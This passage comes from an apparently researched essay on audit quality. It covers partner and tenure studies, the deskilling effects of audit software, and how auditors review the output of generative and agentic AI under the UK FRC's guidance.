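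Firms also don't assign clients to partners at random. After a restatement, the partners who remained tended to have larger clients with more debt and less stable cash flows. A partner with several misstatements may be a poor auditor or have difficult clients. If a firm gives its riskiest clients to its best partners, those partners could even look worse than average.

Chi, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of audit partner pre-client and client-specific experience on audit quality*, separated the experience Taiwanese partners had before taking on a client from the experience they gained with that client. Both kinds of experience were associated with better audits, as measured by accruals, and with lenders' views of the accounts, as measured by interest rates. Earlier experience mattered at the start of an engagement but had no effect once the partner had been with the client for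 at least five years. This suggests that a new partner relies at first on what they learned from other clients, and later on what they know about the client itself.

One of the two Taiwanese studies looked at unusual accruals and the other at whether misstatements spread across a partner's clients, so their different findings on whether time with a client helps may not conflict. A partner might get better at limiting a client's optimistic estimates without becoming less likely to repeat a mistake made on another client's audit.

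Partners do only part of the work. Stice, Stice and White (2022), in *The effect of individual auditor quality on audit outcomes*, combined employees' performance evaluations into a score for each audit office. Clients of offices with better-rated staff were less likely to restate, and the ratings of senior managers and directors accounted for most of this link. Offices with better-rated seniors instead issued more warnings that a client might go out of business. The restatement results fit the experiments in which managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors, which can leave a large misstatement in the accounts. The quality of the whole team had a much larger effect than that of any one rank. However, a performance evaluation is the firm's opinion of an employee, and supervisors may give better ratings in offices where the clients cause less trouble.

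### Why studies of tenure disagree

Tenure is how long an auditor has served a client. A long-serving auditor knows the client's business and its usual mistakes, but may have grown friendly with the managers or stopped looking closely. Regulators tend to worry about these risks. The European Union requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions, while the US Congress blocked a similar plan in 2013.

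Most research links longer auditor tenure to better audits. Singer and Zhang list studies in which companies with newer auditors had more restatements, more fraud and lower-quality earnings. One of these studies used a Big Four firm's internal assessments and found that audits of SEC-registered clients scored lower in the first year than in later years. *Auditor Attributes and Audit Effectiveness Through the Lens of Accounting Errors* (2026), a study of 266 large Australian companies over 11 years, reports fewer accounting errors where the audit firm and partner had served longer, and more where the partner had changed. Errors were also rarer where the firm or the partner specialised in the client's industry.

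Singer and Zhang object that bad accounts may cause short auditor tenure, rather than the reverse. A company with bad accounts is more likely to quarrel with its auditor, and either may then end the relationship. Short tenure would then be associated with bad accounts even if new auditors were just as good as long-serving ones.

They avoided this problem by studying how long misstatements lasted. They took 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013 and measured the auditor's tenure only up to the year each misstatement began, so the misstatement's length couldn't affect the tenure. Compared with misstatements under auditors of medium tenure, those under auditors who had served three years or less were about 9% shorter, and those under auditors who had served 11 years or more were about 6% longer. The average misstatement affected 1.2 annual reports, so these differences are small. Each extra year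 of tenure lengthened misstatements by about 2% in the first ten years and had no clear effect after that.

Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were misstated. They found that misstatements that had begun in 2000 or 2001 ended sooner at former Andersen clients than at similar companies that kept their auditors. A fresh look seems to have helped, but the new auditors also had unusually strong reason to suspect anything Andersen had approved, so an auditor who takes over an ordinary client may not look as hard.

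The PCAOB's figures are similarly ambiguous. On average, 29% of companies with serious restatements had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies in general, so companies that had just changed auditors were about three times as likely as the rest to have a serious restatement. The new auditors may have found what the old ones missed, or the change may have been a sign of trouble that was about to come out anyway.

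Long-serving auditors could also be better at preventing misstatements and still look slower at discovering them. Singer and Zhang studied only companies that restated, which leaves out any misstatement the auditor caught before the company published it. In this invented example, two auditors each face 100 misstatements, of which 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard:

| | New auditor | Long-serving auditor |
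|---|---|---|
| Easy misstatements missed, each lasting one year | 40 | 10 |
| Hard misstatements missed, each lasting three years | 15 | 15 |
| Total missed | 55 | 25 |
| Average length of those missed | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The long-serving auditor misses fewer than half as many misstatements, but the ones that get through last longer because most of them are hard to find. So the Australian result and Singer and Zhang's could both be right. Nobody can check this from restatements alone, since the 75 misstatements the long-serving auditor caught would never appear in the data.

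Forced changes of auditor are another way to deal with companies that quarrel with their auditors. Italy has required them since 1975. One Italian study that Singer and Zhang cite found higher abnormal accruals in the first three years after a forced change than later, which supports long tenure. But another Italian study found no change in the first year, and a study of South Korea and Brazil found less manipulation of profits after those countries introduced the rule.

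Much of this evidence concerns how long audit firms have served their clients, which is a poor measure of what any one person has learned. US law now makes partners leave a client after five years, so a firm that has served a client for 11 years has had at least three partners in charge, and probably many more staff. Knowledge of the client may be in the workpapers and the rest of the team. *Effects of new clients on the audit quality of an audit partner's existing portfolio*, a thesis on US audits from 2017 to 2021, is consistent with this. When partners took on new clients, the quality of their existing audits fell, as measured by accruals. The decline came mainly from clients that were new to the whole firm. When only the partner was new, the team already knew the client and could presumably spare the partner some of the work.

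### Auditors who once prepared accounts

These studies of audit outcomes measure experience as years of auditing, years with a client or years in an industry. An auditor can gain all of these without keeping a company's books, so the studies, like the diagnosis experiments, don't compare auditors who used to prepare accounts with auditors who never did.

*Can individual auditors' career advancements predict audit partner quality?* (2026) is the closest in method. It used the professional networking profiles of more than 2,000 US partners. Partners who had moved from a less prestigious audit firm to a more prestigious one did better audits, as measured by accruals and by warnings that a client might fail. Because both jobs were in auditing, this is evidence about ability and ambition more than about experience preparing accounts. But such profiles usually list jobs outside auditing too, so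 researchers could use them to find partners who had once worked as company accountants.

Researchers would still have to separate the effect of bookkeeping experience from that of industry knowledge. A partner who used to run the accounts department of a bicycle maker may audit bicycle wholesalers well because she has kept similar books, or because she knows the trade. It would be fairer to compare her with a partner who has spent just as long in the bicycle trade, but always as an auditor.

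## When software prepares the work auditors learned on

Today's senior auditors spent their first years checking invoices, stock counts and reconciliations. Software now does some of that work, so new auditors may not get the same practice. Accounting researchers already worried about this in the 1990s, when the software was much simpler.

### Decision aids and what their users know

In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to the facts of a case, hoping to save labour and share scarce expertise. Within about a decade the firms had largely abandoned the systems. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton tried to explain why in their 1998 theory of technology dominance. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory and reviews the evidence for it.

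According to the theory, inexperienced people rely on such systems most. Experienced people rely on them when the task is complex, they know the system well, and it approaches the problem as they would. Relying on the system improves decisions if the user is about as expert as the system, but novices risk making worse decisions. The theory also predicts that auditors who use a system for years lose the skill it replaces, and that a profession that depends on such systems adds less to its own knowledge.

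Auditors used to learn some skills by doing work that software now does. Experienced auditors can forget those skills without practice, and new auditors may never learn them.

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, looked for such effects at three international audit firms. Each firm had its own audit support system, and some systems gave auditors more guidance than others. The researchers asked auditors to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without using the system. Auditors who normally worked with little guidance listed more of the relevant risks.

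They call the study exploratory. With only three firms, it's hard to separate the software's effect from that of differences in training, clients or recruitment. Listing risks also tests memory, so the result doesn't show that the auditors with more guidance would have missed more misstatements.

Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared only two firms, but their results are harder to explain by recruitment alone. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, report that in that study, auditors from the firm with the more formal audit process did as well as the others on two simple tasks but significantly worse on two complex ones. Weaker recruits might have done worse on all four, unless the simple tasks were too easy to show a difference.

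Sutton and colleagues also describe an experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008), in which some management accountants learned with a computerised knowledge system and others by searching printed material. Those who used the system did better on projects during the training. Several weeks later, when nobody could look anything up, they remembered less and performed worse than the others. A firm that judged the system only by the work people did with it would have thought it trained them better.

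Users may not realise how little they have learned. In one study that Sutton and colleagues cite, novice auditors using a support system were overconfident about their own knowledge. In another, novices readily admitted they didn't really understand what they were doing. Sutton and colleagues treat both as evidence of lost skill, but the second group is in a better position, because people who know they don't understand can ask for help.

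### Designing software that teaches

Arnold and colleagues tested whether better software design could reduce the problem. They studied insolvency work, in which accountants take over a failing company and decide whether to close, sell or rebuild it. Over three days, 67 junior insolvency staff in Australia worked through reconstructed cases, most of them with an expert system. One version arranged 25 kinds of information on the screen the way experts mentally group them, while another listed them alphabetically. The system explained its reasoning either automatically or only on request.

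Before and after the training, the staff arranged items on a screen to show how closely they thought the items were related. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the experts' arrangement and counted anything above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Version of the system | Average score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
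| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The layout had a statistically clear effect (p = 0.01), while the evidence for an effect of the explanations was weak (p = 0.10). But the staff who used the expert layout had looked at the experts' arrangement for about two days before they had to produce one in the test. They may have remembered the arrangement without understanding the reasons for it.

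The groups also differed from the start, because firms chose which session to send people to. Nearly half of the final gap between the groups using the two layouts with explanations on request existed before the training (0.036 of 0.075), although the researchers' analysis allowed for this. Every group used the system, so the experiment can't show whether even the best version teaches as well as working without the system.

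### Accountants who forgot how to do a task

Some of the most detailed evidence of how people lose a skill comes from accountants who prepare records. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. The researchers had set out to study automation in general, but in the first interviews experienced accountants said they were struggling to do a task that software used to do for them. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software's supplier and one from the national association of accounting firms.

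The task was to keep clients' records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This is difficult because accounting and tax rules often spread an asset's cost over time in different ways. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler buys a machine for $100,000. It spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After three years, it has charged $30,000 in its accounts and deducted about $57,800 for tax. Someone has to track the difference of about $27,800 and a similar one for every other asset.

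From 2008 a program did this work for AccComp and produced finished tax reports. The mistakes that used to prompt questions from the tax office disappeared. The accountants gradually stopped checking the reports, keeping up with the tax rules and following what the program was doing. They could have the program display explanations of its calculations, but they rarely did. Managers saw no problem either, and relied on one employee to stay up to date and teach the rest.

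Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Relying on software makes a task easier immediately, whereas practice takes a long time to do so. As people come to trust the software, they pay less attention and lose skill. The task then becomes harder to do without the software, so they rely on it even more.

In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that couldn't do the task. The employee who knew the most about it left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old program had been doing so. The program's supplier had to send consultants to correct the figures. The accountants then relearned the task by reconstructing the program's old calculations, studying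 the rules, working through example cases and attending compulsory courses. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

The researchers didn't measure anyone's skill before or after, so the study depends on what people remembered. It includes both people who lost a skill and people who never fully learned one. One accountant, with 15 years at the firm, had become unsure how to do something she once knew. Two others, who had joined the department at about the time the program arrived, had never learned the finer points.

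The program also did the job well for seven years, apparently with fewer errors than the accountants had made by hand. A firm that was certain it would always have such a program might reasonably accept the loss of skill. But AccComp's accountants were still legally responsible for the reports. Their job had changed from preparing the reports to reviewing them, and they had largely stopped reviewing. If the program had made a mistake in its fifth year, they would probably have missed it and sent the report to the tax office.

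Athow (2025) reports that two experts in automation now have similar concerns about AI.

### AI in audit firms

The software in those studies did narrow, predictable jobs. Generative AI can write a summary or a memo from almost any document, and agentic AI can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, with some freedom to choose the steps.

In a trial, KPMG had 100 AI agents review a major company's financial statements while human auditors worked on the same job, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, which draws on a Financial Times report. KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said that the agents went "deeper" than the human team and at times asked "better questions". But people told the agents what to do, gave them data from earlier audits, checked their work throughout and signed off the results. An accountant also had to step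 in when an agent failed on a regulatory point.

Burnet said that the technology couldn't yet handle thousands of audits and that many companies' data wasn't clean enough for it. But KPMG planned to extend the project to 20 more companies, and PwC was running a similar trial.

Burnet was describing a service that her firm hopes to sell, and an agent that asks good questions can still miss a misstatement. KPMG could test the agents by planting errors in a copy of a client's accounts, then counting how many errors the agents and the human team each found and how many false alarms each raised.

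Many auditors have been using AI for more modest work. In a Gartner survey that ITPro cites, 93% of audit leaders used it in some way, but only 30% used it for audit testing or writing test scripts. They more often used it for research, planning, drafting reports and brainstorming risks. Dowling and colleagues found that roughly this last ability, thinking of risks, was weaker among auditors whose software gave them more guidance.

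The law firm DAC Beachcroft says much of the wider market is waiting before committing significant resources, and many firms are considering how automation might affect their team structures and career paths. ITPro reports that KPMG and PwC cut graduate recruitment in the year before its article. It doesn't say AI was the reason, and firms also hire fewer graduates when business is slow. Either way, these firms will have fewer people with junior experience to choose from when they need managers.

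### The UK regulator's guidance

In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, announced what it called the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. Hinks (2026), in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*, reports that the FRC warned that people will remain accountable for audit quality. The accountancy body ICAEW (2026) advises auditors to start with the worked examples because the guidance takes time to digest.

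The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a language model's output can be fabricated, incomplete, distorted, badly reasoned or contradictory. Auditors can also misuse a correct answer. For example, a tool might search a contract for leases and summarise only those sections. An auditor who took this for a summary of the whole contract could miss other obligations that belong in the accounts.

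The FRC wants reviewers to be able to spot a tool's likely faults and to know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's answer over other evidence. It suggests that reviewers sometimes form their own view to compare with the tool's, for instance by identifying the risks of misstatement themselves. Doing this before reading the tool's list would probably help. Joseph and colleagues suspected that an auditor's own first idea makes it harder to switch to another, and a well-written list from a machine could have the same effect.

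The guidance lets firms review a tool's output less extensively if the tool has performed well in tests and their staff know how to use it. Firms may also accept a higher risk of faulty output if the tool reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. For example, a tool that misreads a few contracts could meet this condition if it reads all of them when the auditors would have had time for only 30.

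The FRC mentions that firms could lose human knowledge and expertise over time, but it excludes this risk from its guidance, which covers only the quality of audits that use the tools. This omission is significant because the guidance depends on competent reviewers, and firms have mostly trained reviewers by giving them the work that the tools may now do.

### Fewer cases or more

The pessimistic view is that juniors will no longer see the errors that earlier auditors learned from. They may also lose instruction from seniors, who may correct a mistake in a software-prepared workpaper without explaining it to anyone.

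The optimistic view is that much of the old work taught juniors little, and that software could show them more errors sooner. Suppose a client has 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are wrong. A staff auditor who tests 30 by hand will find 0.6 errors on average. If software checks all 10,000 and flags 400, a junior who investigates the flags might see 150 errors in one audit, along with 250 correct invoices that looked suspicious. Telling the two apart would be good practice in diagnosis.

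But the junior would not see the 50 errors that the software missed, which are the ones a person most needs to catch. They would also be hard to find by chance, because only about one in 190 unflagged invoices is wrong. A junior who tested 30 of those invoices would find no errors about 85% of the time. The flagged errors could also give a misleading idea of which kinds of error are common, just as audit files can.

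Seeing more cases may not be enough to teach juniors. Bonner and Walker's trainees learned nothing from practice without feedback, and a junior who clears 400 flags against a deadline might get no more feedback than they did. In the insolvency experiment, staff who used the plainest version of the software came no closer to organising the facts as experts do, even after working through a series of cases and receiving feedback on them. The experiment covered only three days of training and used one narrow measure, but it is evidence against the idea that juniors will learn simply because software brings them more cases.

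It isn't certain that juniors must do all the old work first. In Carrasco's experiment, students who had prepared tests found more mechanical errors only in some conditions, and no more conceptual ones. A reasonable compromise might be for juniors to do some tests by hand and then explain every difference between their results and the software's. The FRC notes that teams trying out a tool before full certification often also carry out the full traditional procedure. Firms could use this duplicate work for training, although they would lose some of the time the tool was meant to save.

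### Reviewing the output of AI

People in many other jobs now review text, code or analysis produced by AI. Auditors are a useful precedent because they have long judged work that others prepared. But most of the research is about people reviewing accounts or other people's workpapers, so applying auditors' experience to AI output is an inference.

Serious errors will probably be rare here too, which makes them harder to catch. AccComp's accountants stopped checking a program because it was almost always right. If other reviewers do the same, a more accurate tool could leave more errors after review. Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its answers wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, so 1% of answers are wrong after review. If a new version gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the mistakes, 1.2% of answers are wrong after review. With these invented figures,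 the new version is an improvement only if reviewers catch more than half of its mistakes.

Feedback on reviewing AI output may be easier to arrange than feedback in auditing, which often comes late or not at all. A code reviewer can often run the code within minutes, although someone reviewing a ten-year forecast has to wait as long as any auditor. An organisation can also mix known mistakes into the AI output that people review, and tell them the same day which ones they missed. The FRC suggests that, before auditors use tools, the tools be tested on unusual cases and known weaknesses. Firms could reuse the faulty answers from those tests to train reviewers, though the FRC doesn't propose this.

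Errors can be harder to spot when AI writes fluently. In a person's workpaper, a figure that doesn't add up may be the first sign that the preparer misunderstood the test. The FRC warns that a language model's text can sound coherent while distorting the meaning of its source, and that some tools' output sounds confident even when it is wrong. Reviewers who are used to judging a colleague's work partly by how careful it looks may therefore trust AI output too much.

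The method auditors use to test inventory should help them check what software prepares. One of the FRC's examples is a tool that summarises board minutes and cites a numbered passage for each statement. A reviewer can follow the citations back to the minutes to find statements that the tool invented or distorted, much as an auditor tests whether recorded bicycles exist. This won't reveal anything the tool left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the minutes and look for each important matter in the summary, as an auditor testing completeness starts in the warehouse. The reviewer can look first at the numbered passages that the summary never cites.

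Reviewers' knowledge of which mistakes are common may also go out of date faster than auditors' knowledge has. The causes of misstatements seemed to change over the nine years between the 1988 and 1997 audit records, but a supplier can replace an AI model much more often. The FRC suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool if an update materially changes its performance. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, the people who review its work will probably need retraining. One model may also make the same mistake for every client, whereas different clerks tend to make different ones. A reviewer could overlook such a mistake hundreds of times, but noticing it once shows them what to look for elsewhere.

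Knowing why an error leaves particular traces should remain useful for longer. A missing purchase distorts the same accounts whether a clerk or a program left it out, so an auditor can recognise the pattern without knowing which one kept the books. Summaries and legal memos have no double entry to connect one mistake to another, so their reviewers will more often have to check the source.
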